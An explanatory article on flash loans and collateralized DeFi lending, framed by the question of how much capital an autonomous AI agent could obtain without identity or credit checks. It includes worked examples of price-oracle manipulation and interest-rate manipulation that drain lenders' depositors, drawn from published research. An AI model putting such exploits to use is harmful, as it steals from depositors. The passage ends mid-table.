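# Flash loans and permissionless DeFi lending: what capital software can borrow without a credit check

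## What a lender checks, and how a blockchain can replace the check

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is a set of financial services, chiefly lending and trading, that run as programs on a blockchain instead of inside a bank. A blockchain is a database of transactions that many computers share and update together. Most DeFi services are permissionless: any account can use them, and no operator identifies the user or approves the request. A DeFi protocol is a set of programs that together offer one service. A lending protocol will lend to an account with no name, income or credit history attached. To protect its money, it requires the borrower either to repay inside the same transaction that pays out the loan (a flash loan) or to first deposit assets worth more than the loan.

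Neither method requires the borrower to be a person. An autonomous agent, software that controls a blockchain account and decides on transactions without a human approving each one, can borrow on the same terms as anyone else. How useful this is to the agent depends on which parts of an ordinary credit check a blockchain can replace.

### What a bank does before it lends

A bank identifies the borrower, estimates whether they will repay, and relies on the courts if they don't.

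In the United States, the law requires banks to identify their customers. The federal rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. If the customer is a company, the bank can ask for documents proving that it exists, such as certified articles of incorporation. The bank must also check the customer against government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

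Estimating repayment takes more judgement. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the international body of bank supervisors, tells banks to consider the purpose of the loan, the source of repayment, the borrower's history and the borrower's expected cash under various scenarios. With a new borrower, the bank should also consider reputation and "legal capacity to assume the liability". Under the guidance, collateral cannot substitute for an assessment of the borrower or make up for missing information. Seizing collateral can use up the profit on a loan, and whatever left the borrower unable to repay may also have reduced the collateral's value.

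A promise to repay has value to a bank because a court can order the borrower to keep it or let the bank take the borrower's property.

The check also benefits people other than the bank. *DeFi lending*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022), describes screening as how banks direct scarce savings to their best uses. Checking names against terrorist lists protects the public, and would be just as necessary if every listed person repaid on time.

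### Why software fails all three steps

An AI agent has no passport, taxpayer number or articles of incorporation, so it cannot pass an identity check in its own name. Its legal status causes the trouble at the other two steps. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. According to its *AI and the Law* (2025), AI systems currently have none of these rights or obligations. A lender therefore has nobody to sue and no property of the borrower's to seize.

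The position in the United States is the same, and some states are trying to make it permanent. Four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have barred AI personhood by statute, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes these laws. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Missouri House bill, as introduced, would prevent AI systems from being treated as the owner or controller of any property, including financial accounts.

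Software comes closest to passing a lender's checks when the lender estimates whether it will repay. An agent might have a long public record of transactions at one blockchain address, which a lender could study. But the agent can abandon that address and open another for free, so a default would not appear in the new address's record. The law also does not recognize the agent as the owner of any income the record shows.

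One way around this is for a person or company to borrow from a bank and let software spend the money. AI Frontiers points out that the new state laws do not settle whether software may run a corporation, but if it did, the company would still owe the debt. Under the identification rule, a US bank that cannot otherwise verify a company asks about the individuals with authority or control over the account. Software can therefore spend money a bank has lent only if a person or company agrees to be the borrower.

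### Accounts, transactions and gas

On Ethereum, the network on which much of DeFi runs, a user's account belongs in practice to whoever holds its private key, a secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters. Software can generate such a key at random, and creating the account costs nothing, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation. The holder signs each instruction with the key, and the network verifies the signature but cannot tell whether a person or a program produced it. A statute like the Missouri bill could settle who owns the assets in an account, but it would not change who can sign for them. A developer who keeps a copy of an agent's key has as much control of the account as the agent does.

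The second type of account is a smart contract, which has no key. It is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and runs exactly as written when another account calls it. A DeFi lender is one smart contract or several working together. It lends from a liquidity pool, a contract holding assets that users have deposited for others to borrow or trade against.

Those assets are mostly tokens, units of value that a smart contract tracks. Ethereum's own currency, ether (ETH), needs no such contract. A stablecoin is a token meant to stay worth one unit of a currency, usually the US dollar. Dai and USDC are two common examples.

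To move any of this, the holder of a key sends a transaction, a signed set of instructions, and pays a fee for the computing it requires. The unit of computing work is gas, and people use the same word for the fee. *Gas and fees*, also from Ethereum's documentation, gives the formula:

fee = units of gas used × (base fee + tip)

The network sets the base fee, and the sender adds a tip to get the transaction into the next block, the next batch of transactions the network records. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units. At a base fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit and a tip of 2 gwei per unit, it costs 0.000252 ETH, or about 50 cents if one ether is worth 2,000 dollars. Flash loans need far more computing. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, found some that used over 4 million units, which would cost more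 than 96 dollars at the same prices. An agent therefore needs a little ether to pay the fee before it can borrow anything.

### All or nothing

Atomicity makes lending to strangers possible. A transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none does. The Bank of Canada paper *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025) traces the idea to database design, where a half-finished update can be worse than no update.

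Suppose an agent writes a transaction that buys ether on one exchange, sells it on another, and then checks whether the agent has more dollars than it started with. If it doesn't, the last instruction reverts the transaction, which cancels both trades. The ledger then shows the same holdings as before, except that the agent has still paid for gas.

Qin and colleagues used 6.4 million transactions to estimate how much a trader loses without this protection, when other people's transactions come between the two halves of the trade. With 5,000 transactions in between, the expected reward in the Dai/ether market fell by about $123, give or take $1,375. The average loss is small compared with the spread, so on these figures atomicity helps traders more by protecting them from bad luck than by adding to their profit.

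### A pool that sets its own price

Many blockchain exchanges have no list of buyers and sellers. A trader deals with a liquidity pool that holds two assets, and a formula sets the price. The simplest is the constant-product rule:

x · y = k

Here x is the amount of one asset in the pool, y is the amount of the other, and k is a number that a trade must leave unchanged. Take a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollars in stablecoins, so that k is 2 billion. For a very small trade the price is y/x, or 2,000 dollars per ether. A trader who takes out an amount a of ether must put in enough dollars, d, to restore the product:

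(x − a)(y + d) = k, which gives d = a · y / (x − a)

The average price per ether is therefore y/(x − a), which rises as the trader takes more ether because the denominator shrinks. The table leaves out the trading fee that a pool normally charges.

| ETH bought | Dollars paid | Average price | Pool's price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,002 | 2,002 | 2,004 |
| 10 | 20,202 | 2,020 | 2,041 |
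| 100 | 222,222 | 2,222 | 2,469 |
| 500 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A trader who buys half of the pool's ether pays twice the starting price on average and raises the pool's price to four times the starting price. Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expected and the price paid, and it is 100% in the last row.

Such a distortion does not usually last, because other traders will rush to sell ether to a pool that pays 8,000 dollars for it. But no one else can trade in the middle of an atomic transaction, so the buyer can push the price to 8,000 dollars, do something else, and sell the 500 ETH back for the same 2,000,000 dollars. Without fees, the round trip costs only gas, and it gains nothing unless another contract uses the false price in the meantime.

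### Where a contract gets its prices

Some contracts do act on such prices. A contract that lends against ether needs a price for ether, and the source it reads that price from is its price oracle. The oracle can be an exchange pool on the same blockchain. Qin and colleagues explain that this appeals to DeFi's designers because they want to avoid relying on trusted third parties, and any contract can read a pool's price. Qin and colleagues also show that a flash loan can distort that price.

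Suppose a lending contract takes its ether price from the pool above and asks for collateral worth 150% of each loan. A borrower with 15 ETH, really worth 30,000 dollars, should get at most 20,000. If the borrower first pushes the pool's price to 8,000 dollars per ETH, the contract values the same ether at 120,000 dollars and lends 80,000. The borrower then restores the pool's price, never repays the loan, and gains 50,000 dollars at the expense of the contract's depositors.

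The alternative is to bring in prices from outside the blockchain, which requires trusting whoever reports them. A dishonest reporter can corrupt every contract that relies on the data, which Aramonte and colleagues call the oracle problem. In 2022 they found no clear rules for how oracle providers are paid or vetted. Both options carry risk. The same bulletin cites Venus, a lending platform that suffered more than 100 million dollars in credit losses after an attacker manipulated a price.

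### Two substitutes for trust

Atomic repayment leaves the borrower no time to default. The lending contract sends out the tokens, the borrower's other instructions run, and the contract then checks whether the borrower has returned what it owes. If the amount falls short, the whole transaction reverts, as if the tokens had never left. The lender therefore doesn't have to predict whether the borrower will repay or go to court to recover the loan. Mandin puts the lender's default risk at zero. Qin and colleagues agree, leaving aside the chance of a flaw in the contract itself.

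A DeFi loan that lasts longer than one transaction must be overcollateralized, meaning that the borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. A borrower who deposits $150 worth of ether to take out $100 in stablecoins loses more by disappearing than by repaying. Qin and colleagues reported collateral requirements of 125% to 150% in 2020 and attributed them to the lack of legal enforcement. In 2022, Aramonte and colleagues gave a range of 120% to 150% and attributed it to anonymity, since a lender cannot screen a borrower it cannot identify. The two explanations are compatible, because the collateral has to replace both the credit check and legal enforcement.

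This is what the Basel Committee tells banks not to do. Smart contracts resolve part of its objection, because the contract holds the collateral from the start and needs no foreclosure proceedings to take it. The rest of the objection is that collateral can lose value, which code can't prevent. Ether can lose a third of its value, so protocols force a sale of the collateral when its value falls too close to the debt.

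Both substitutes protect only the lender. Neither involves checking the borrower against a list of suspected terrorists, asking what the money is for, or recording who received it. A bank has a financial reason to do some of this because a bad borrower costs it money, but a lender that can't lose money to a bad borrower doesn't have that reason.

### Borrowed, held and gained

Claims about how much money software can get hold of in DeFi often run together three different quantities.

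The size of a flash loan measures capital borrowed only for an instant. Qin and colleagues describe a July 2020 trade in which someone borrowed 2.048 million USDC, exchanged it for Dai in one pool, exchanged the Dai back in another at a slightly different price, and repaid the loan, with about 16,182 dollars left over. The trader had the use of 2 million dollars, but only during that one transaction and on condition of repaying it all. Totals of flash lending exaggerate the capital available even more. If a pool lends the same million dollars in a hundred transactions, the volume is 100 million, though the pool never had more than one million to lend.

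An overcollateralized loan gives the borrower money they can still spend next week, but they must lock up assets worth more than the loan. A borrower with 15 ETH, worth 30,000 dollars, can lock it up to borrow 20,000 dollars and pay for servers or staff. The loan turns part of the borrower's wealth into a form that is easier to spend.

Wealth gained is the change in what the borrower owns minus what the borrower owes. Borrowing alone adds nothing to it, since every dollar received comes with a dollar of debt. In the July 2020 trade, the borrower gained $16,182, less than 1% of the loan, from a difference in prices. In the manipulated oracle example, the $50,000 came from other people's deposits.

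An agent that starts with just enough ether to pay for gas can borrow millions for the length of one transaction. It can't get an overcollateralized loan, which it could hold for longer, until it has earned, received or stolen something to deposit.

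## How a flash loan works and what it can pay for

In July 2018, Marble, a start-up project on Ethereum, proposed lending money for the length of a single transaction and called this "flash lending". Its developers wanted more people to use decentralized exchanges, which then handled a tiny share of crypto trading. They hoped to attract arbitrageurs, who buy an asset at a lower price in one market and sell it at a higher price in another, by letting them trade without money of their own. According to *Introducing Marble*, a crypto.news report on the launch, the public test version held two ether, which also served as a reward for anyone who found a flaw in the code.

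Marble had the idea first, but Mandin attributes the first successful version to Aave, a lending protocol. Aave published its contract on January 8, 2020, and the first flash loan followed on January 17, for $33.10 in Dai, apparently to fund an arbitrage trade. Cao, Zou and Cheng (2021) write in *Flashot* that some protocols' code may have implicitly allowed such loans since 2019. Within months of Aave's launch, the trading protocols dYdX and Uniswap had their own versions. Qin and colleagues reported that Aave had more than a billion dollars available for flash loans by September 2020.

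### Three designs

The simplest design, the basic flash loan, takes tokens from a liquidity pool and returns the same kind of token. On Ethereum, the borrower first has to put a smart contract of their own on the blockchain, because the lender hands control to that contract halfway through the loan. Aave's documentation for version 3 of its protocol gives the sequence:

1. The borrower sends a transaction asking Aave's pool for an amount of a token and naming the contract that will receive it.
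2. The pool transfers the tokens and then calls a function in the borrower's contract.
3. That function carries out whatever the borrower has programmed, such as a series of trades.
4. The borrower's contract authorizes the pool to take back the loan plus a fee.
5. The pool takes the money. If the money or the authorization is missing, the whole transaction reverts.

The fee in version 3 starts at 0.05% of the loan, and a governance vote can change it. In 2020 Aave charged 0.09%.

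A flash loan can be no larger than the pool's current balance, which excludes deposits that other borrowers have already taken out. Ethereum's standard for flash loans, which is meant to let borrowers deal with different lenders in the same way, includes sample code that sets the maximum at everything the lender holds of the token.

Some blockchains require less preparation. On Algorand, a borrower can take a flash loan without a contract by bundling ordinary transactions, with the loan first and the repayment last, into a group that succeeds or fails as a whole. Algorand's developer site, which promotes its own network, points out that an Ethereum trader may pay to install a contract and then find that someone else has taken the opportunity. A trader can reduce that risk by installing a general-purpose contract in advance and sending it new instructions for each trade.

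The second design, the flash swap, comes from exchanges. Uniswap's *Flash Swaps* explains that a trader can withdraw up to all of a pool's reserves of either token before paying. By the end of the transaction, the trader must either pay with the other token or return what they took plus a small fee. Uniswap checks the repayment with the constant-product rule. After it deducts 0.3% of whatever the trader sent in, the product of the two reserves must be greater than before.

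Suppose a trader uses a flash swap to withdraw 10 ETH from the earlier example's pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollars. The trader can repay either about 10.03 ETH or about 20,263 dollars. The dollar amount is the same as an ordinary purchase of 10 ETH would cost with the 0.3% fee, but the flash swap lets the trader pay after using the ether.

How much a trader can usefully take also depends on how they repay. A trader who returns ether can withdraw almost all of the pool's ether, but one who pays in dollars faces a price that rises without limit as the pool empties, so the last few ether would cost more dollars than anyone has.

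In the third design, the flash mint, the issuer of a token creates new units for the borrower and destroys them when the borrower returns them, so no pool is needed. According to Mandin, MakerDAO, the organization behind Dai, introduced flash mints in September 2021. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote*, the proposal to activate them, set a limit of 500 million Dai and a fee of 0.05%. Mandin later found that the fee was zero.

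That limit is a policy choice, which governance makes, according to the *Dai Flash Mint* documentation from Sky, formerly MakerDAO. The *Flash Mint Module* documentation from Opus, a smaller protocol, says it caps flash mints of its token, yin, at a percentage of the yin in circulation. With no cap, the only limit is the largest number the contract can store, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 10⁷⁷ of the token's smallest units. Ethereum's standard describes such loans as "bounded by computational constraints instead of asset ownership constraints".

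A flash mint removes the limit on the size of the loan, but a borrower still can't buy 10⁷⁷ dollars' worth of anything. Someone who mints 500 million Dai to buy ether, for example, must buy it from pools that hold a limited amount, and the price rises as the pools drain.

| Design | Source of the tokens | Limit on the loan | What the borrower returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic flash loan | Lending pool | Pool's balance of that token | Same token, often plus a fee |
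| Flash swap | Exchange pool | Pool's reserves of that token | Either of the pool's two tokens, plus a fee |
| Flash mint | Newly created by the issuer | A cap the issuer chooses, or the largest number the contract can store | Same token, sometimes plus a fee |

### What the lender earns and still risks

A flash loan costs the lender nothing once the code exists, because the borrower pays the gas and returns the money before anyone else could have used it. Mandin argues that this pushes fees toward zero, since any lender can undercut another without losing money. Fees typically range from 0% to 0.3%. In early 2021, Cao and colleagues listed dYdX's fee as 2 wei, which is two billionths of a billionth of an ether. Flashbots' *flash loan basics*, a guide for programmers, recommends borrowing from the exchange protocol Balancer because it charges no loan fee. Because flash lending earns so little,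 it is a sideline for protocols that already hold deposits for trading or ordinary lending.

Mandin calls this sideline risk-free because atomic repayment rules out default, but that depends on the code checking repayment correctly.

Algorand's developer site gives an example of a faulty check, in which a lender's contract accepts one repayment for two loans. Users build the transaction groups themselves, so the contract has to confirm that each loan in a group has its own repayment. If it doesn't, a thief could keep the second loan, which could be everything in the pool.

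A lender can also lose money when its repayment check works. Ethereum's standard describes a hypothetical issuer that flash-mints its own token and lets holders redeem it for another asset, which the issuer borrows from a third party. An attacker mints and redeems a huge amount of the token, making the issuer borrow up to its limit. The attacker then pushes up the interest rate on that borrowing until the issuer's collateral no longer covers its debt, and profits from the forced sale of the collateral. In a simpler case in February 2020, the lending platform bZx got back the 7,500 ETH it had flash-lent but lost money on a second loan the borrower took out in the same transaction.

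The borrower's contract can have flaws too. Aave warns borrowers never to leave money in the contract that receives flash loans, because an attacker can misuse that money. Ethereum's flash loan standard describes one such attack, in which a stranger takes out loans in the contract's name and lets the fees drain it. This can happen if the contract has given a lender standing permission to collect repayments and doesn't check who requested a loan. An agent that writes its own borrowing contract takes on this risk, though it can keep the contract empty between loans.

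### When borrowing beats using one's own money

A trader who has money can choose between keeping it ready for the next opportunity and borrowing when the opportunity comes. Mandin sets out the choice as a maximization problem:

maximize ρ · [π(A) − F · (Rf + θf)] − K · R, subject to F + K ≥ A

The trader chooses A, F and K. The symbols mean:

- A: the money put into the trade
- π(A): the profit from a trade of that size, before the cost of funding it
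- F: the part of A that comes from a flash loan
- K: the trader's own money, held ready
- ρ: the probability that an opportunity turns up
- Rf: the lender's fee per dollar borrowed
- θf: the extra gas per dollar borrowed
- R: the interest each dollar of K could have earned elsewhere

A dollar of the trader's own money costs R whether or not an opportunity turns up, because it sits idle either way. A borrowed dollar costs Rf + θf, but only when the trader has a use for it. The flash loan is therefore cheaper when

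ρ · (Rf + θf) < R

Suppose each period is one day, the lender charges 0.05% of the loan, and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, or about 0.0137% a day. Ignoring gas, borrowing costs less than keeping cash ready if an opportunity turns up on fewer than about 27% of days. If gas adds another 0.05% of the loan, the threshold falls to about 14%. A trader who finds an opportunity every day should keep cash ready, unless a lender with no fee and a cheap network make the loan almost free.

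Because every cost in the model is proportional to the money used, the best choice is always to fund the trade entirely with a loan or entirely with one's own money. Real gas costs aren't proportional to the size of the loan. Borrowing a million dollars takes roughly as much computing as borrowing a thousand, so θf shrinks as the loan grows. Mandin found that the loan itself tends to account for 60% to 90% of the gas in flash loan transactions on Ethereum. That cost may exceed what a small trade earns but is minor for a large one.

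The model also assumes that the trader can hold as much capital as they like. Mandin lists a shortage of capital as a separate reason to borrow, and it is the only reason that matters for an agent with nothing but gas money. Such an agent has K = 0 and only has to check whether the profit will cover the fee and the gas.

### An arbitrage trade with and without a loan

Two exchange pools have different prices for ether. Pool A holds 1,000 ETH and $2,000,000, so its price is $2,000. Pool B holds 1,000 ETH and $2,200,000, so its price is $2,200. A trader can buy ether in A and sell it in B. This example ignores swap fees and gas for now.

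If the trader spends d dollars in pool A, the constant-product rule gives them

a = 1,000 · d / (2,000,000 + d)

ether. Selling that ether in pool B brings in 2,200,000 · a / (1,000 + a) dollars. Substituting the first expression into the second and subtracting the d dollars spent gives the profit:

profit = 1,100,000 · d / (1,000,000 + d) − d

The profit is highest when one more dollar spent in A brings back exactly one dollar from B:

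d = √(1,000,000 × 1,100,000) − 1,000,000 ≈ 48,809

The trader borrows $48,809, buys 23.82 ETH in pool A and sells it in pool B for $51,191. The gain is about $2,382, or $2,358 after a 0.05% loan fee. The two pools now have the same price, about $2,099, so repeating the trade would not make a profit.

| Dollars spent in A | Dollars received from B | Gain | Gain after 0.05% fee on a loan of that size |
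|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,473 | 473 | 470 |
| 25,000 | 26,829 | 1,829 | 1,817 |
| 48,809 | 51,191 | 2,382 | 2,358 |
| 75,000 | 76,744 | 1,744 | 1,707 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | cannot repay |
| 200,000 | 183,333 | −16,667 | cannot repay |

A trader with $5,000 gains $2,358 with the flash loan and about $473 without it. A trader who already has $48,809 gains nothing by borrowing and would save the $24 fee by using their own money.

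Beyond $48,809, a larger loan lowers the profit. Each additional dollar buys ether in A at a higher price than the ether will sell for in B, and at $100,000 these losses cancel the earlier gains. A borrower who took $200,000 and spent it all would be $16,667 short, and the transaction would revert unless they made up the difference. Even if the lender had a billion dollars available, the most profitable trade would still be $48,809.

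If both pools were a hundred times larger, with the same prices, the best loan would be about $4.9 million and the gain about $238,000. Flash loans help most with trades this large, because few traders keep millions of dollars idle in the right token. But other traders can take out the same loan, and only the first to trade gets the profit.

Uniswap's 0.3% fee in each pool reduces the best trade to about $45,900 and the gain to about $2,090 before the loan fee. At the gas prices used earlier, a flash loan transaction that needed 4 million units would cost another $96.

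The trader could avoid the loan fee with a flash swap. They would first take 23.82 ETH out of pool A, then sell it in pool B and use $48,809 of the proceeds to pay pool A. They would pay only the swap fees, which the trade incurs anyway.

### Liquidations and changes to existing loans

Another lawful use of flash loans, besides arbitrage, is liquidation, the forced sale of collateral that has lost too much value. The lending protocol relies on an outsider to repay the debt in exchange for the collateral at a discount. Suppose a borrower owes 10,000 Dai and the liquidator can collect ether worth $10,500. A liquidator with no Dai can flash-borrow 10,000, repay the debt, receive the ether, sell it for about 10,500 Dai and return 10,005. They keep about $495, less gas and any loss from selling into a thin market.

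Flash loans can be very large. Cao and colleagues traced a transaction of November 26, 2020, in which a bot borrowed about 46 million Dai from a Uniswap pool to liquidate an account on Compound, a lending protocol. As with arbitrage, the use of these loans is limited by outside opportunities, because a liquidator can repay only debts that other people have let go bad.

Flash loans also help people who already have a DeFi loan and want to change its terms. In a collateral swap, the borrower exchanges one kind of collateral for another. Say someone owes 20,000 USDC against 15 ETH worth $30,000, has already spent the USDC, and now expects ether to fall against bitcoin. To get the ether back they would ordinarily need 20,000 USDC in hand. With a flash loan, the following happens in one transaction:

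1. They flash-borrow 20,000 USDC and repay the debt.
2. The lending protocol releases the 15 ETH.
3. They exchange the ether for a token that tracks the price of bitcoin, and deposit that as collateral.
4. They borrow 20,010 USDC against it and repay the flash loan with its $10 fee.

A collateral swap leaves the borrower with almost the same debt but different collateral. A debt swap changes the currency of the debt, for instance from Dai to USDC, but not the collateral. The borrower pays off the old loan with flash-borrowed Dai, takes out a new loan in USDC, and exchanges the USDC for Dai to repay the flash lender.

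A borrower can also use a flash loan to repay an existing loan, recover the collateral and sell just enough of it to repay the flash loan. Morpho's *Flash Loans*, documentation from another lending protocol, suggests this as a way to avoid the penalty for liquidation. It also suggests using a flash loan to build a leveraged position, which is a bet larger than the trader's own money. A trader with 10 ETH worth $20,000 could flash-borrow $20,000, buy 10 more, deposit all 20 and borrow $20,010 against them to pay the flash lender. The trader now gains or loses twice as much when the price of ether moves.

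An agent with only gas money has no collateral to swap or debt to refinance, so it is left with arbitrage and liquidation. Mandin also lists wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate a market's volume) and attacks on other contracts.

### Why only the profit survives

Suppose an agent flash-borrows a million USDC and, in the same transaction, sends it to a company that rents out computing power. The agent's contract then has nothing with which to repay the lender, so the transaction reverts, which cancels both the loan and the payment. The company sees that the transaction failed and has no reason to provide any computing power.

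Choosing a faster supplier doesn't help, because whatever the agent buys with the borrowed money has to produce the repayment before the transaction ends, and a transaction contains only operations on the blockchain. Smart contracts can deliver tokens within a transaction, but a server or a worker needs more time to do anything useful, and the supplier has to keep the payment after the transaction ends.

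Suppose the company instead sold tokens that its customers could redeem for computing later. The agent could buy a million dollars' worth inside the transaction, but to repay the lender's million USDC, it would have to sell the tokens or use a million dollars it already had.

The accounts come out the same way in every case. Let W be the agent's wealth before the transaction, L the loan, f the fee rate, π the profit from whatever the agent does with the money, and g the gas. Its wealth afterwards is

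W + L + π − L · (1 + f) − g = W + π − f · L − g

The borrower must repay a flash loan, plus a fee, within the same transaction, so it keeps only the profit from the trade. In the arbitrage example, the agent borrows $48,809 and finishes with $2,358 before gas, which it can later spend on servers or anything else. To make a million dollars, it would need about 424 similar trades, each using a new price gap, because each trade closes the gap it exploits.

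Some protocols use this restriction as a defence. Holders of Sky's token can lock it up to vote on the protocol's rules, so someone might flash-borrow enough of it to win a vote. According to Sky's *Security Mechanisms*, voters cannot use locked tokens in the block in which they deposit them. A flash borrower must return the tokens before that block ends and therefore cannot vote with them.

Without such a defence, a flash loan can have a lasting effect even though the principal must be returned. Ethereum's standard describes a hypothetical lender that fixes a borrower's interest rate based on how much money is in its pool at that moment. An attacker flash-mints a quintillion tokens and deposits them, which pushes the rate down to 0.00001%. The attacker then borrows a million tokens against $1.5 million of their own ether, withdraws the quintillion and returns them. The million-token loan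 remains, at an interest cost of 10 cents a year. The attacker saves almost all the interest but still had to post more collateral than they borrowed.

One version of Aave's flash loan lets the borrower keep some or all of the borrowed tokens as an ordinary debt with a variable interest rate, instead of repaying them within the transaction. The borrower needs enough collateral in the pool, or permission from another account to borrow against that account's collateral. Otherwise the transaction reverts, as it does when a standard flash loan isn't repaid.

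## Loans that outlast one transaction: collateral, and lending without it

The collateralized loans that DeFi borrowers can spend outside the blockchain usually have no due date. Borrowers can keep the money as long as the collateral is worth enough.

### Where the money comes from

On Aave and Compound, depositors put tokens into shared pools and earn interest from borrowers. Each depositor gets a receipt token, such as Aave's aUSDC or Compound's cUSDC, and can later exchange it for the deposit plus interest. Aave held about $34 billion in July 2025, half of all DeFi lending deposits, according to the Bank of Canada staff paper *DeFi Lending: Returns, Leverage, and Liquidation Risk* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026). Compound is smaller but among the top five, according to *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (2025).

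MakerDAO creates new Dai when a borrower locks up collateral, so it doesn't need a pool to lend from. The borrower can sell the Dai for any other token. Bertomeu, Martin and Sall (2026) point out in *Measuring DeFi Risk* that this makes Dai holders the lenders. They have given up something of value for a token backed by other people's collateral.

Morpho divides its lending into separate markets, each with one kind of collateral and one token to borrow. Whoever creates a market picks its liquidation limit from a list approved by Morpho's governance, and according to Morpho, nobody can change the limit afterward. On Aave, token holders can vote to change the limits, and contractors can make day-to-day adjustments within set bounds, according to Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*.

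### How much $100 of collateral can borrow

Aave sets two limits for each asset it accepts as collateral. The maximum loan-to-value ratio (LTV) caps how much someone can borrow against the asset. The liquidation threshold is a slightly higher ratio of debt to collateral, and once the debt passes it, anyone may force a sale of the collateral. Without this gap, a borrower who took the maximum could be liquidated almost immediately.

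The protocol combines the threshold and the debt into one number. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula:

health factor = (value of the collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt

Liquidation becomes possible when the health factor falls below 1. If the borrower has deposited several assets, the formula uses their average threshold, weighted by value.

Suppose a borrower deposits ether worth $100, with a maximum LTV of 80% and a liquidation threshold of 83%. They can borrow at most $80 in stablecoins. If they borrow the full $80, the health factor is 83/80, or 1.0375. The collateral's value must stay above 80/0.83, or $96.39, so a price fall of about 3.6% exposes the borrower to liquidation. In general, the price can fall by a fraction of 1 − 1/(health factor) before the loan can be liquidated.

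| Amount borrowed against $100 | Health factor | Price fall that allows liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2.08 | 52% |
| $60 | 1.38 | 28% |
| $70 | 1.19 | 16% |
| $80 | 1.04 | 3.6% |

Ether can easily fall 3.6% in an afternoon, so a borrower who plans to leave a loan unattended for a month would borrow much less than the maximum, or run software that adds collateral when the price drops. An agent can add collateral at any hour, but it needs some to spare.

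Interest also increases the debt. At 5% a year, an $80 debt reaches $83 in about nine months, which is enough to trigger liquidation if the price of ether stays the same and the collateral earns nothing.

An error in price data can have the same effect as a real fall in price. In March 2026 Aave's oracle valued wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards for helping to run the network, about 2.85% too low. The error set off about $26 million in liquidations, according to Miller (2026) in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*. The $80 loan in the example would have narrowly survived an error of that size.

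### How the forced sale works

Say the ether falls by 4%, to $96. A liquidator repays the $80 debt and receives $84 worth of ether, which is the amount repaid plus a bonus, here 5%. The borrower keeps the remaining $12 of ether and the $80 they borrowed. They started with $100 and now have $92, having lost $4 to the price drop and $4 to the liquidator.

Aave allows full repayment here because the position is small. If the debt and the collateral are each worth at least $2,000 and the health factor is above 0.95, a liquidator can repay only half the debt. With amounts a thousand times larger, the liquidator would repay $40,000 and take $42,000 of ether. That would leave $54,000 of collateral against a $40,000 debt and raise the health factor to 1.12. The borrower would lose $2,000 to the bonus, instead of $4,000 under full repayment.

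Morpho allows liquidators to repay everything at once and uses one limit, the liquidation loan-to-value ratio (LLTV), where Aave uses two. Morpho's *Blue Liquidation* gives the formula for what the liquidator receives per dollar repaid:

payout = the smaller of 1.15 and 1 / (0.3 × LLTV + 0.7)

At an LLTV of 86%, the payout is about $1.044, a 4.4% bonus. At 50%, the formula gives $1.176, which the cap reduces to $1.15. A larger bonus makes sense at lower limits because they usually go with more volatile collateral, whose price could fall before the liquidator sells it.

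The bonus comes out of the borrower's collateral for as long as there is enough of it. Bertomeu and colleagues work out when there isn't. Lenders get all their money back if

value of the collateral ≥ debt × (1 + bonus)

In the $80 example, that means $84. Liquidators can act once the ether has fallen by 3.6%, and lenders start to lose money only if it falls by 16% before a liquidator acts. If the ether drops straight to $70, a liquidator who expects a 5% bonus will repay only $66.67 of the loan, because that entitles them to all the collateral. The other $13.33 is bad debt, which nobody has a financial reason to repay.

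Morpho's newer vaults, which spread depositors' money over several markets, pass that loss on to depositors by reducing the value of every share by the same proportion. In many other pools, bad debt stays on the books until someone decides to cover it. Depositors who leave early can then withdraw in full at the expense of those who stay, so everyone has a reason to leave first.

### Interest rates that rise as the pool empties

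A pool's utilization is the share of its deposits that is out on loan. Most protocols use a formula that raises the interest rate as utilization rises, slowly at first and then steeply. Suppose a pool's annual rate rises in a straight line from zero when nothing is borrowed to 5% at 90% utilization, then in a steeper line to 45% at full utilization. Borrowers pay 2.5% when utilization is 45% and 25% when it is 95%. The steep increase encourages borrowers to repay and attracts new deposits before the pool runs out of money.

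Before any fee to the protocol, depositors earn

deposit rate = borrowing rate × utilization

because the interest from the money on loan has to cover the idle money too. Chiu and Danisman report that borrowers had taken 83% of Aave's USDC on average, and that depositors earned 5.46% a year while the protocol kept 0.63%. Those figures imply that borrowers paid about 7.3%. Dai borrowed from MakerDAO is an exception, since governance sets that rate by vote.

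Utilization also limits how much anyone can borrow, however much collateral they have. Aave's deposits on Ethereum peaked at about $30 billion in Chiu and Danisman's data, with about $12 billion on loan. Most of the other $18 billion was in ether-related tokens that people had put up as collateral and few wanted to borrow. USDC and USDT, the two main dollar stablecoins, made up about 15% of deposits, and about four-fifths of them were already on loan, so the dollar stablecoins still available to borrow came to roughly 3% of all deposits.

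### Borrowing against borrowed money

A borrower can use the loan to buy more ether, deposit that ether and borrow again. Starting with $100 and borrowing 80% each time, they deposit $100, then $80, then $64, and so on. The total approaches

100 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 100 / (1 − 0.8) = $500

This is five times the starting amount. The debt approaches $400, so the borrower's equity (what they own minus what they owe) is still $100. The table excludes interest and trading costs.

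| Times borrowed | Ether deposited | Debt | Equity | Price fall that allows liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 | none |
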